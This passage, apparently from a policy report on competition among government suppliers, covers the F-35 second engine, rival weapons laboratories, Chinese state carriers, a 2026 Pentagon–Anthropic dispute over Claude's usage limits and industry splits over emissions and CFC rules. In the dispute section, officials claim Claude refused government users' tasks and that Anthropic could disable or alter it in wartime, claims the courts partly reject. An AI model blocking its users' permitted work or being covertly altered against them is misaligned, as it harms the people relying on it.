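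A government can also lose its second supplier when one supplier buys the other. For years the Pentagon kept both Hughes and Raytheon producing the AMRAAM air-to-air missile, but it was left with one supplier when Raytheon bought Hughes's defence business in the 1990s.

### The F-35's second engine

Congress tried to repeat the engine contest for the F-35, the fighter meant to replace much of the American fleet. From 1996 it required the Pentagon to develop an alternative to Pratt's F135 engine, which became GE and Rolls-Royce's F136. According to the Congressional Research Service's *F-35 Alternate Engine Program*, the Pentagon asked for money for the F136 until 2006 and then tried every year to cancel it. Congress kept funding the engine anyway until 2011. The Pentagon ended the programme that April, and in December the two companies gave up trying to continue it at their own expense. By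 then Congress had provided at least $2.5 billion.

Opponents of the second engine argued that it would take money from the aircraft. One programme official estimated that the Pentagon would have to buy 50 to 80 fewer F-35s over five years. Defence Secretary Robert Gates added that there would be little to compete for. The Navy and the Marine Corps wanted only one type of engine because ships have little room for spare parts, and he expected European buyers to choose the engine that Rolls-Royce helped make, which left only the Air Force to compete for. The Air Force's chief of staff said that engines had become much more reliable since the 1980s, so the Pentagon no longer had the problem that had made the first contest necessary.

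Supporters replied that F-35s would make up 95 per cent of American fighters by 2035, so a fault in a single type of engine might ground nearly all of them. They also pointed to Pratt's costs. In July 2009 Pratt reported that the price of an F135 had risen by 24 per cent, from $6.7 million to $8.3 million. That September GE and Rolls-Royce offered a fixed price after the first few batches, and two weeks later Pratt offered to cut its own price. In December 2010 Pratt agreed to a fixed price for the fourth batch, reportedly 16 per cent below the third. Prices would have fallen somewhat with practice anyway, but the timing of Pratt's offer suggests that the rival engine put pressure on Pratt even before anyone had bought one.

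In 2007 three official studies used the same data to estimate how much competition would have to save to pay for itself. GAO estimated 10.3 to 12.3 per cent. The Pentagon's cost analysts estimated 21.1 per cent before allowing for the time value of money and 25.6 per cent after. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon, estimated 40 per cent.

Much of the disagreement comes from what each percentage is a percentage of. Sullivan's testimony gives these figures, in billions of 2002 dollars, for the rest of the programme:

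| | Pratt alone | Extra cost of an even split |
|---|---|---|
| Development | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Engines | 17.6 | 3.0 |
| Initial spares, training and depots | 3.2 | 0.1 |
| Running and maintaining the engines | 31.6 | 0 |
| Total | 53.4 | 4.5 |

The $3.0 billion for engines is the cost of lost learning. If competition reduces only the price of the engines, it has to cut a $20.6 billion bill by 22 per cent to recover $4.5 billion, which is close to the Pentagon's first figure. If it also reduces the cost of spares, training and thirty years of maintenance, the bill is about $55 billion, so the required saving is about 8 per cent. GAO took the second approach, but its figure is higher than 8 per cent, mainly because the extra costs come early and most of the savings come decades later, when they are worth less.

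The Congressional Research Service's summary describes GAO's figure as a saving on procurement, which makes GAO's disagreement with the Institute for Defense Analyses look larger than it was. When the Institute included maintenance, the saving it thought the second engine needed to break even fell from 40 to 18 per cent. This still differed from GAO's figure, partly because the Institute put the investment at $8.8 billion in 2006 dollars. It expected competition to save 11 to 18 per cent, so by its estimate the second engine would at best break even. It also noted that the Pentagon had rarely made companies compete on purchase price and maintenance together, as they would have to do here.

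Three years later the Pentagon calculated that one engine and two would cost about the same, largely because Congress had already paid for much of the F136. It still cancelled the F136 because it did not expect the long-term savings to justify spending another $2.9 billion up to 2016, according to GAO (2011). On those numbers, the choice depended on how much it was worth paying to reduce the risk of a grounded fleet. All three 2007 studies had agreed that a rival engine would bring benefits besides savings. The Air Force still uses competition where both engines already exist. Defense Daily reports that GE beat Pratt for later batches of F-15EX engines, in a contract worth up to nearly $1.6 billion.

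### Engines and AI models

A second source of AI should be much cheaper than a second source of engines. Companies develop frontier models mainly for other customers, much as the B-1 programme paid for part of GE's fighter engine, and they can copy a finished model at almost no cost. If splitting an order for 1,000 engines did not reduce the savings from production experience, and installing and approving the second product cost only $100 million, competition would have to save only 1 per cent to cover that cost. Models also last for months rather than decades, so the buyer can hold new contests often. These are good reasons to think that a government could keep several AI providers competing without the huge costs that ended the F136.

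Gates's objection about the Navy still applies, though. A ministry may have contracts with four providers, but if each of its units builds its software around one of them, the providers compete only for the units that could realistically switch. The cost of keeping a choice open is spread across hundreds of separate systems, where it is easier to neglect than a single line in a defence budget.

The engine contest also worked because the Air Force knew what it wanted and could measure it. Officers could count throttle cycles, hours between repairs and engines removed from aircraft, and write those numbers into a warranty. In 1970 the Air Force had asked Pratt for thrust, and Pratt delivered it, but durability problems followed. An AI buyer could write a similar warranty for price, speed or availability, but less easily for safety, which is harder to measure.

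Neither Pratt nor GE ever objected to what the Air Force did with its aircraft. They quarreled with it over money, responsibility and who would get the work. The contest is therefore good evidence that rivalry can make a supplier improve a product and take on more of the risk when it fails, but weak evidence about whether companies will give up restrictions on how a customer uses what they sell. Even to get a better product and terms, the Air Force had to overcome the fact that it wasn't Pratt's only customer. Officers thought for years that Pratt's senior managers cared more about the commercial airlines, and most AI providers have far more private customers than Pratt had.

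### Two weapons laboratories

Governments have also used rivals when buying knowledge instead of equipment. In 1952 the US Atomic Energy Commission set up a second nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, alongside Los Alamos, which had built the first atomic bombs. The physicist Edward Teller had campaigned for it because he thought Los Alamos was developing the hydrogen bomb too slowly. Many of the Commission's scientific advisers opposed a second laboratory, fearing that it would divide a small pool of experts.

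Livermore's first test explosions were failures. It then built its reputation on small, light weapons, and won the work on the warhead for the Navy's Polaris submarine missile after promising more than Los Alamos was willing to. As a newcomer, it had reason to try designs that an established laboratory could safely ignore. Rivalry may also have encouraged it to promise too much, since early versions of the Polaris warhead had serious faults.

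The second laboratory also helped the government to judge the first. Very few outsiders could tell whether a design would work, and most of those who could had worked at one of the two laboratories. With two teams, officials could ask each to examine the other's designs. These reviews became more valuable after the United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992, because disagreements about a design could no longer be settled by a test explosion. They are the closest parallel to having one AI provider examine another's model, but the government owned the weapon designs and could order both laboratories to share them. An AI company has good reason to keep its methods from a competitor.

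The laboratories sometimes agreed about nuclear testing and sometimes did not. In 1963 Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, supported the treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, while Teller opposed it. The Senate could hear both sides. But a complete ban would have threatened both laboratories, and in the late 1970s their directors together urged President Carter not to agree to one. No ban followed, though the military also opposed it and relations with the Soviet Union were worsening, which makes it hard to say how much the directors achieved. The laboratories competed for every new warhead but shared an interest in continuing to test them, so a president would not have got independent advice on testing by asking both.

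### Rivals with one owner

China has gone further by creating competition among companies the state controls. It broke up its telephone monopoly, and three carriers, China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, now compete for customers nationwide. The Communist Party chooses their top executives and has more than once moved the head of one carrier directly to the top job at another.

This gives the state control that no buyer of fighter engines had. It can compare three managers who do almost the same job and promote the best one, which is yardstick competition applied to careers. It can also stop the rivalry when it becomes expensive. When the carriers were each building their own masts, the government had them pool the work in a joint company, China Tower. An executive who may be running the competitor next year has little reason to ruin it, and is unlikely to refuse an instruction from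 the people who will decide his next post.

The same arrangement makes the carriers less useful as independent sources of information. Three managers who want the same promotion have reason to outdo one another on whatever the Party measures and to keep quiet about problems that would embarrass it. Customers may get cheaper calls, but the carriers are unlikely to expose mistakes in government policy.

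The US government cannot move the head of OpenAI to Anthropic, and American AI executives don't owe it their jobs. This makes their companies harder to control than the Chinese carriers, but also more likely to tell the government something it doesn't want to hear.

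## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and the search for substitutes, 2026

In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for two purposes, and the Pentagon set out to replace Claude with models from Anthropic's rivals. The two sides still disagree about each other's motives but agree on most of the events, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes at length.

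### Four contracts and one classified model

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave four frontier AI companies, Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, contracts worth up to $200 million each to help it develop AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). But Anthropic's Claude was the only model on the department's classified networks at the time.

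Claude's lead in national security work had taken time to build. Intelligence and defence agencies had used it since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for that work, through Anthropic's partners. Anthropic also held a Top Secret facility clearance, received after 18 months of vetting. A rival with an equally good model could not have caught up just by charging less.

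Claude Gov came with fewer restrictions than the public version. Its users could analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but they had to agree not to use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. In February people close to the talks disagreed about whether Anthropic could tell if the military was keeping to these limits. The California court later found that it could not. Anthropic could not see what military users typed into the model, and it could enforce the usage policy only as a contract.

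The other three providers worked on unclassified systems. They had agreed to lift the safeguards that apply to ordinary users, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*. This was a small concession because, one person told Axios, staff on those systems mostly wanted help with tasks such as making PowerPoint slides. Accepting "all lawful purposes" on classified networks, where the military plans operations, was a bigger step.

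### The two uses Anthropic refused

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's own AI platform. The Pentagon said Anthropic would have to drop all its use limits and let the military and its contractors use Claude for anything lawful. Anthropic gave up most of the limits but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Officials said it had presented 25 pages of restrictions and ended up with two, according to a New York Times report that ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*.

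Anthropic had different reasons for the two bans. It thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to select and attack targets without human control, given how grave a mistake could be. That objection would weaken as models improved. It opposed mass surveillance because lawmakers had not anticipated what AI could do with information about Americans, and better models would make that problem worse. Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) lists information the Pentagon can already collect, including social media posts and concealed carry permits.

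Pentagon officials objected mainly to a supplier deciding such questions. They said there was a large grey area around both limits, and that the military could not negotiate each case with Anthropic or risk Claude blocking a task without warning. Michael later said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to call them in real time if it wanted an exception. Hegseth said that Raytheon does not tell the military how to use its missiles.

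The Raytheon comparison is only partly right. The military can test a missile for its one job before buying it. A general-purpose model can attempt tasks that nobody has tested, and its developer may know more than the customer about where it fails. This is a good reason for the military to want Anthropic's advice, but a weaker reason to give Anthropic a veto, since the Pentagon could hear the advice and decide for itself.

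Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell also said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to WFMD. If so, Anthropic's two limits would have restricted the Pentagon very little. But Parnell was talking about surveillance that the law already forbids, whereas Anthropic was worried about lawful analysis of data that agencies hold or can buy.

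### The ultimatum

By mid-February officials were openly threatening to cut Anthropic off. One told Axios that no option had been ruled out, but conceded that the other companies were "just behind" in specialised government applications. Another source said senior defence officials had been frustrated with Anthropic for some time and welcomed the chance for a public fight.

The department was also negotiating with the other three providers about classified work. Only xAI had agreed to allow all lawful use of its models there, and officials did not see Grok as a full replacement for Claude, according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight*. xAI had also gone further than the others towards autonomous weapons. It was the only frontier provider to bid in the Pentagon's contest for autonomous drone software, while OpenAI took part only to translate voice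 commands into digital instructions. OpenAI and Google, which might have been able to replace Claude, had not yet accepted the all-lawful-use standard. Officials said they were confident that both would, but people familiar with the talks were much less sure.

Amodei and Hegseth met on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the department had many other vendors that had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and bar it from working with the department, its partners or any other agency. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private companies to serve national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without its limits.

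The two threats contradict each other, since using the Defense Production Act would have meant treating Anthropic as essential to national security, while the designation treated it as a danger. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the California ruling, took this as evidence that officials did not really fear sabotage. The contradiction also suggests that they doubted their substitutes were good enough.

On 26 February Amodei refused publicly, and employees of OpenAI and Google signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position. That evening Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told his staff in a memo that OpenAI had the same "red lines" and that the dispute was no longer just between Anthropic and the Pentagon but "an issue for the whole industry". In Che and colleagues' theory, a bystander who expects to be attacked next has a reason to join the fight. Altman had such a reason, but he also wrote in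 the memo that OpenAI was seeking its own agreement for classified work.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments such as the Pentagon that relied on it. Just over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even on work unconnected with the military. Within hours OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon.

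OpenAI had been negotiating with the Pentagon before the ban, and the dispute had sped up the talks, so it might have reached an agreement even if Anthropic had kept its contract. But the ban made signing more attractive by giving OpenAI a chance to replace Claude. Waiting would have put more pressure on the Pentagon to compromise with Anthropic, and might also have let Google sign first.

### What OpenAI and Google accepted

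OpenAI says its contracts also contain limits. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes the version OpenAI published in July, which is close to what Anthropic had wanted.

| | Anthropic's position in February | OpenAI's account of its contracts in July |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No mass domestic surveillance |
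| Weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No directing autonomous weapons systems |
| Other decisions | No further limit | No high-stakes automated decisions |

The Pentagon probably accepted this from OpenAI partly because of the wording. In his memo Altman proposed a contract that would allow any use except those that were "unlawful or unsuited to cloud deployments", and gave domestic surveillance and autonomous offensive weapons as examples. Under that wording, OpenAI rules out surveillance because the law does, so the Pentagon can say that the law is the only limit. If government lawyers decided that a particular kind of data analysis was lawful, OpenAI's limit might no longer cover it, whereas Anthropic's ban would have applied regardless. The July summary doesn't quote the clauses that would show how closely OpenAI's final contract follows the memo.

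OpenAI also relied more on technology. It wanted to run its models only in the cloud, keep improving its own safeguards, and have researchers with security clearances track how the military used the models. A model that runs only in the cloud is hard to use inside a drone that has to operate without a connection, but it could still choose targets from a data centre and send them to weapons over a network. In a memo to employees that later leaked, Amodei called the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal "safety theater".

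OpenAI asked for more influence over the model after delivery than Anthropic had. Axios expected officials to object, as they had to Anthropic's demands, but they signed the agreement. This makes it harder to believe that the Pentagon broke with Anthropic only because it could not tolerate a supplier's control. Amodei thought Anthropic was out of favour partly because it had not supported Trump and had supported AI regulation. The Pentagon might answer that it trusted OpenAI, but not Anthropic, to cooperate in a crisis.

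Michael's emails suggest that the two sides' terms had become similar. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a risk, Michael wrote to Amodei about the latest draft: "I think we are very close here." Lin concluded that the government would plausibly have made a quiet deal with Anthropic after punishing it in public.

Google's position is harder to compare. In May it signed one of the eight agreements for classified work. According to TechSpot, several of the eight companies have said the military will not use their technology for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. The Pentagon says those uses would be illegal and has asked the companies to trust its oversight. Google, like the others, accepted the phrase that Anthropic refused, whatever other conditions its contract contains.

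In the worked example at the start, each company could only hold out or accept. OpenAI took a middle position, accepting the government's principle while keeping limits it could show to its staff and customers. That option makes it easier for a government to divide companies, because a company can sign without feeling it has abandoned the others. It also means the government may get less than "all lawful purposes" suggests.

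### Two designations and two rulings

Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March under two statutes, and Anthropic sued over both. Section 3252 of the law on the armed forces lets the department keep a supplier out of its national security systems, and the supplier can challenge that in a federal district court. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 gives agencies a similar power, but suppliers must take challenges straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

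In California, Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising them in public, and had not given it a proper chance to respond beforehand. She also found that section 3252 does not allow the department to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with a designated company.

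The government's main written justification was a four-page memo dated 2 March, in which Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. The evidence showed that Anthropic can't access a model after delivering it, and that the military has to install a new model to change the one it uses. The government later dropped the claim that Anthropic had such access, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque. Its remaining justification was distrust of Anthropic, which Michael linked in his memo to the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

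Government lawyers also argued that Anthropic might secretly build its own values into a model whatever the contract said. Lin took this as a concession that Anthropic could not have avoided punishment by accepting the Pentagon's terms on 27 February. If she was right, the designation could still frighten other companies, but it was a poor way to make Anthropic give in, because a threat gives a company no reason to comply if it will be punished anyway.

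The D.C. Circuit had refused in April to suspend the designation under the 2018 act because it did not want to manage the military's choice of AI suppliers during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude and that these had stopped it from doing work for government users more than once. A dispute over whether Anthropic's terms barred Claude from an overseas operation had also left the department unsure that the model would do what it needed.

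Lin had reached a different view of some of the same incidents. The refusals that the government kept citing involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial Claude, and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. Amodei had also told the department before the ban that he did not object to Claude's use in the overseas operation. The appeals judges thought that the department could reasonably worry anyway, and gave it more deference because national security was at stake. They found that it had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, and saw no causal link with the company's public statements.

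Differences between the statutes also help explain the opposite results. Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system or "otherwise subvert" it, while the 2018 act covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the appeals court held that the 2018 act doesn't require a bad motive, without disputing that section 3252 does or that Anthropic had none. The majority read "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, so a developer that trains its model to refuse certain tasks can fall under the act without any hostile purpose.

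Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought Congress had been concerned with deceptive and subversive acts. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, highlights her warning that under the majority's reading, any contractor willing and able to enforce limits the department found unreasonable would automatically be a supply chain risk. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether the same would be true of a logistics company that refuses to send staff into a war zone without enough protection.

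The majority's view has some practical sense. If software stops working in a battle, its maker's good intentions don't help the soldiers. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. But OpenAI also claims to limit how its models are used. If such limits are enough to make a company a risk, the department could probably exclude any of several suppliers and choose which one. That discretion is very useful to a government that wants to divide its suppliers, because it can punish the one that refuses its demands and spare the others.

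On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request. They noted that Hegseth had announced the designation four days before making it formally, and concluded that the reasons came afterwards, MeriTalk reported. On 18 November the government urged the court to refuse, saying the case raises no broadly important legal questions, according to Foretek (2026). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed pro-government panels in three major cases since 2018.

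For now the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of its supply chain under the 2018 act, but Lin's ruling still blocks the government-wide ban and the boycott by contractors. Steptoe wrote in October that the department had not posted the formal exclusion order it needs to apply its decision broadly.

### Replacing Claude

The Pentagon kept using Claude after the ban because it had nothing ready to replace it. In early March, *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* (Ticong, 2026) cited reports that American forces were using it in the war with Iran. On 17 March the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to start moving those operations to another model (*Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, Bloomberg Government, 2026). The Marine Corps moved faster and had decided by 20 March not to use Claude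 in Maven (Rozouvan and Barton, *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*).

The department then tried to make it easier for other companies to supply it. EdgeRunner AI, a start-up, signed a contract with the Space Force within weeks of the dispute becoming public, after waiting more than a year for it. Military officials told the company it could get approval to handle classified data within three months instead of the usual 18 or more, according to Military Times. Smack Technologies, another start-up, said the Marine Corps had brought forward its planning software by more than a year. EdgeRunner's chief executive admitted he could not prove that the dispute was the cause.

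Smack's software cuts months of operational planning to about 15 minutes, which is useful but much narrower than what a frontier model does. Approvals could be faster because officials cut pointless waiting or because they checked less, and the promised date alone is not enough to tell which.

In August, officials said that close to 100 per cent of the military systems that had used Claude Gov had switched to another model. But on 10 September, according to Vincent, Michael told reporters that about 90 per cent had switched and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He also said that Maven had finished switching months earlier. Perhaps the officials were counting different things, or the August figure was too optimistic. Both figures count systems that had switched, whether or not they worked as well as before.

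If Michael's figure is right, the Pentagon replaced most of its Claude systems in a little over six months, much faster than the six years the Air Force needed to get a rival engine. This was mainly because the rival models already existed. Officials said that the department had recently added a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release. The migration still missed the President's six-month limit, and six months is a long time to depend on a supplier that the government has called a threat to national security.

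Not all users were happy with the result. One official told Vincent that he paid for Claude at home, where he could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. He blamed the department's platform more than its models, because it did not let him build agents or connect it to his inbox. A better model would not have solved this problem, and neither would more competition among providers.

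In mid-July the Air Force told many contractors to remove Anthropic's products from weapons and control software by 1 September or risk all their business with the Pentagon. Lockheed Martin expected little disruption because it did not rely on any single model, but companies that had built their products around Claude had to prepare for the change. Within a month the Air Force told the contractors that they did not have to remove the products, at least for now.

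### A model that nobody else had

On 7 April, less than six weeks after the ban, Anthropic announced that it would use Mythos for defensive cybersecurity. The model could exploit software flaws as well as find them, so the Pentagon had barred itself from using a potentially powerful cyberweapon. One former official told the New York Times that "panic set in".

Agencies began to make exceptions. NASA had cut off at least some access to Anthropic's services around the end of February, but by mid-April news reports said that NASA and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks, were deploying Mythos. Amodei and senior White House officials met on 17 April to discuss working together on Mythos. The NSA kept using it on what officials called an "experimental" basis, to test American defences and look for weaknesses in the networks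 of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Its senior officials argued that protecting the Pentagon's systems would be much harder without it.

Michael said in May that Mythos was "a separate national security moment", which the government as a whole was handling. This does not necessarily contradict the designation. An analyst can test a model in a controlled setting without building it into a weapon, and a refusal during a test does not delay troops in combat. But Lin thought that a government that genuinely feared sabotage would not have sought such sensitive work with Anthropic, whereas the appeals court regarded the continued cooperation as limited.

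Mythos had no ready substitute, but this did not get Anthropic better contract terms. Anthropic gave national security agencies substantial free help with Mythos, and Michael said in May that the company could do nothing to regain the department's favor.

The government could also control Mythos without finding a substitute. In June it cut off access to the model for foreign citizens, including some of the engineers who had developed it, and lifted the ban two weeks later without a public explanation. Unlike an ordinary customer, which can only take its business elsewhere, a government can restrict whom a company sells to, even when the company's product is unique.

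### What the pressure achieved

By dealing with the providers separately, the Pentagon got eight companies to accept the principle that the law alone decides how it uses their products. This benefits the department, which wanted to settle borderline cases itself. It is less clear how much this changes what the military does, because the department says it never wanted to carry out the uses Anthropic prohibited, and OpenAI says its own contracts still rule them out.

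Anthropic did not give in to the pressure. On 20 November, the day after the company's shares began trading, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was still "definitely" a supply chain risk. He complained that its terms forbade using Claude for battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Those restrictions are broader than the two limits in the California court's account and may be his reading of them. Asked whether the Pentagon used Claude at all, he said it did not use Claude for war activities or for anything Anthropic refused to allow.

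Anthropic had warned the court that the full ban could cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026, and more than a hundred business customers had contacted it with concerns. But the preliminary ruling in California limited the damage, and in November investors valued the company at almost $2 trillion. The lost Pentagon contract was worth at most $200 million over two years. Other providers may conclude that a company with enough private customers can survive refusing the Pentagon, or they may notice that Anthropic needed a successful lawsuit to survive. A smaller company that depended on military contractors might not have survived until the judge ruled.

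The dispute left the Pentagon with months of work replacing a system its users relied on during a war, and with lawsuits in two courts that are not over. The Pentagon was also in the awkward position of wanting a new product from a company it had banned. An orderly change of supplier would have avoided some of this. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help move the department to another provider, and Lin stressed that it was free to choose any provider it liked. The government's best answer is that buying from someone else would not have kept Claude out of products contractors supply. The narrower form of the designation deals with that problem, but the problem does not explain why Hegseth also tried to stop contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

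Nothing in the dispute shows that rivalry made anyone's conduct safer. The government conceded that Claude was no more dangerous than comparable models, so replacing it did not in itself remove the risk of hidden faults that Michael had described. The companies competed for the work by accepting the Pentagon's terms, and the former officials who supported Anthropic fear that other companies will now hesitate to adopt safeguards the department might dislike. OpenAI's cloud-only rule and cleared researchers may provide better protection than Anthropic's contract terms did. Before using each new Claude model, the military and its cloud suppliers already test it on realistic tasks and compare its answers with those of other models and of people. If they ran the same tests on Claude's replacements, they could find out whether the military had moved to safer models or only to more compliant suppliers.

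## When a divided industry gets stronger rules and when it gets weaker ones

Unlike the Pentagon's suppliers, companies in some other industries have broken with their rivals by meeting a limit the rivals called impossible, or by admitting what the rivals denied. Others have competed by being lenient with the customers they were supposed to check. Whether a divided industry gets stronger rules depends largely on what a company can gain by breaking with its rivals.

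### Why a company might want a rule

Regulation rarely costs every company the same, and Falkner (2009) bases his account of "business conflict" on this in *Business and Global Climate Governance*. He accepts that business has a privileged position in politics because governments depend on it for investment and new technology, but he doubts that it often acts as a bloc. Firms that sell in many countries tend to want one set of rules everywhere, while firms that sell only at home tend to resist it. Technological leaders can meet a new standard more cheaply than laggards. A supermarket may win its customers' trust from a strict food rule while its suppliers pay for it, which helps explain why European supermarkets stopped selling genetically modified food against the wishes of biotechnology firms. Each of these splits can give officials an ally inside the industry. Falkner doesn't assume that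 companies will split, because they also work hard to keep their disagreements small.

In 1983 the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained why a company might welcome a rule that raises its own costs. Il Foglio used their idea, called raising rivals' costs, against Amodei's proposal. In a hypothetical example, a leading company makes a product for 90 a unit, and several less efficient rivals make it for 100. Competition among the rivals keeps the price at 100. When a new rule raises costs, the price rises to the rivals' new cost, and the leader loses some sales as a result.

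| | No rule | Rule costs the leader 5 and rivals 15 | Rule costs everyone 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 100 | 115 | 115 |
| Leader's cost per unit | 90 | 95 | 105 |
| Leader's sales | 50 | 40 | 40 |
| Leader's profit | 500 | 800 | 400 |

The leader gains 300 from the uneven rule and loses 100 from the even one. Buyers pay 15 more under either rule, so the public gains only if the rule prevents enough harm to justify the extra cost. A leader's support for a rule is therefore good evidence that at least one company can comply with it, but it does little to show that the rule is worth having.

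### Honda and the 1975 limits

In 1970 Congress required new cars from the 1975 model year to emit at least 90 per cent less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons than 1970 models. American Motors, Chrysler, Ford, General Motors and the truck maker International Harvester all asked for a suspension, according to the Environmental Protection Agency's *Decision of the Administrator* (1973). A few years earlier the Justice Department had accused the big American carmakers of agreeing to hold back pollution controls, so officials had reason to want a witness from outside the American car industry.

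Honda had set up a ten-member research group on air pollution in the summer of 1965 because it expected to export cars, according to its *Introducing the CVCC*. Between 1968 and 1972 it developed the CVCC engine, which ignites a small amount of rich fuel mixture in a side chamber. The flame then spreads to a leaner, cleaner-burning mixture in the main cylinder. A report for the U.S. Department of Transportation found that the engine polluted less and used less fuel than conventional engines of similar output, and that Honda had developed it without government help. In official tests, cars from Honda and Toyo Kogyo, the maker of Mazda, met the 1975 limits over 50,000 miles.

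Honda, a small newcomer to the market, gained a selling point. No official had recruited it, although the law had made its engine far more valuable. Despite Honda's success, in April 1973 William Ruckelshaus, the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), gave the industry another year to meet the limits, but he set interim limits strict enough to anger carmakers, as Time reported. Honda's small car showed that the original limits were possible, but it was weaker evidence that Detroit could convert millions of large cars in two years.

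Detroit's own conduct soon cast more doubt on its claims. According to an article reprinted in the Congressional Record in 1975, General Motors had said in 1973 that putting catalysts in its 1975 cars was out of the question, but by the time of the article 85 per cent of its cars had them. A study for the California Air Resources Board found that carmakers had a long history of calling limits infeasible or too expensive, and that usually regulators then phased the rules in or the costs turned out to be modest. The legal limit probably did more than Honda's example to get catalysts into American cars, but Honda's example made it harder to claim that the limit was absurd.

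### DuPont and the ozone layer

DuPont had far more power over its industry than Honda. In the mid-1970s it owned more than half of American capacity for making chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), and almost a quarter of the world's. CFCs were then used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 two chemists suggested that they could destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont fought restrictions, but it promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat.

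Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, trace DuPont's change of mind to money, fear of regulation and science. American consumers and regulators turned against CFC spray cans in the 1970s, while European governments rejected a ban. As a result, American manufacturers lost an estimated 20 per cent of the world market and were left with too many factories, so inflation-adjusted CFC prices did not rise for more than a decade. DuPont had identified substitutes, but they were more expensive, and no customer would buy them while CFCs were available.

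In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. DuPont's scientists then calculated that growing CFC production would thin the layer significantly, and its managers expected strict American rules unless the industry acted first. In September 1986 the company announced its support for an international limit. A worldwide rule would bind its European competitors too, and create a market for substitutes that DuPont expected to sell at five to ten times the price of the most common CFCs. Refrigerator buyers would hardly notice the increase, because the chemical was a small part of the price.

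Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, says that DuPont single-handedly destroyed the industry's united front. Maxwell and Briscoe say DuPont acted less alone. In their account, it worked to persuade CFC users and other producers, and waited for their joint lobbying group to change its position before announcing its own. European producers suspected that DuPont had made a breakthrough in substitutes, and accepted limits only if output could still grow. Either way, DuPont's support made it much easier for governments to agree in Montreal in 1987 to halve production.

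The next change was more abrupt. In February 1988 three senators asked DuPont to stop making CFCs. Its chairman refused in March but reversed the decision three weeks later, according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*. In between, a scientific panel reported that the ozone layer was already thinning over the northern hemisphere. DuPont then said the treaty wasn't strict enough, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*. Its executives said they had not discussed the financial effect that week, which may be true, but the company had been moving towards substitutes for two years.

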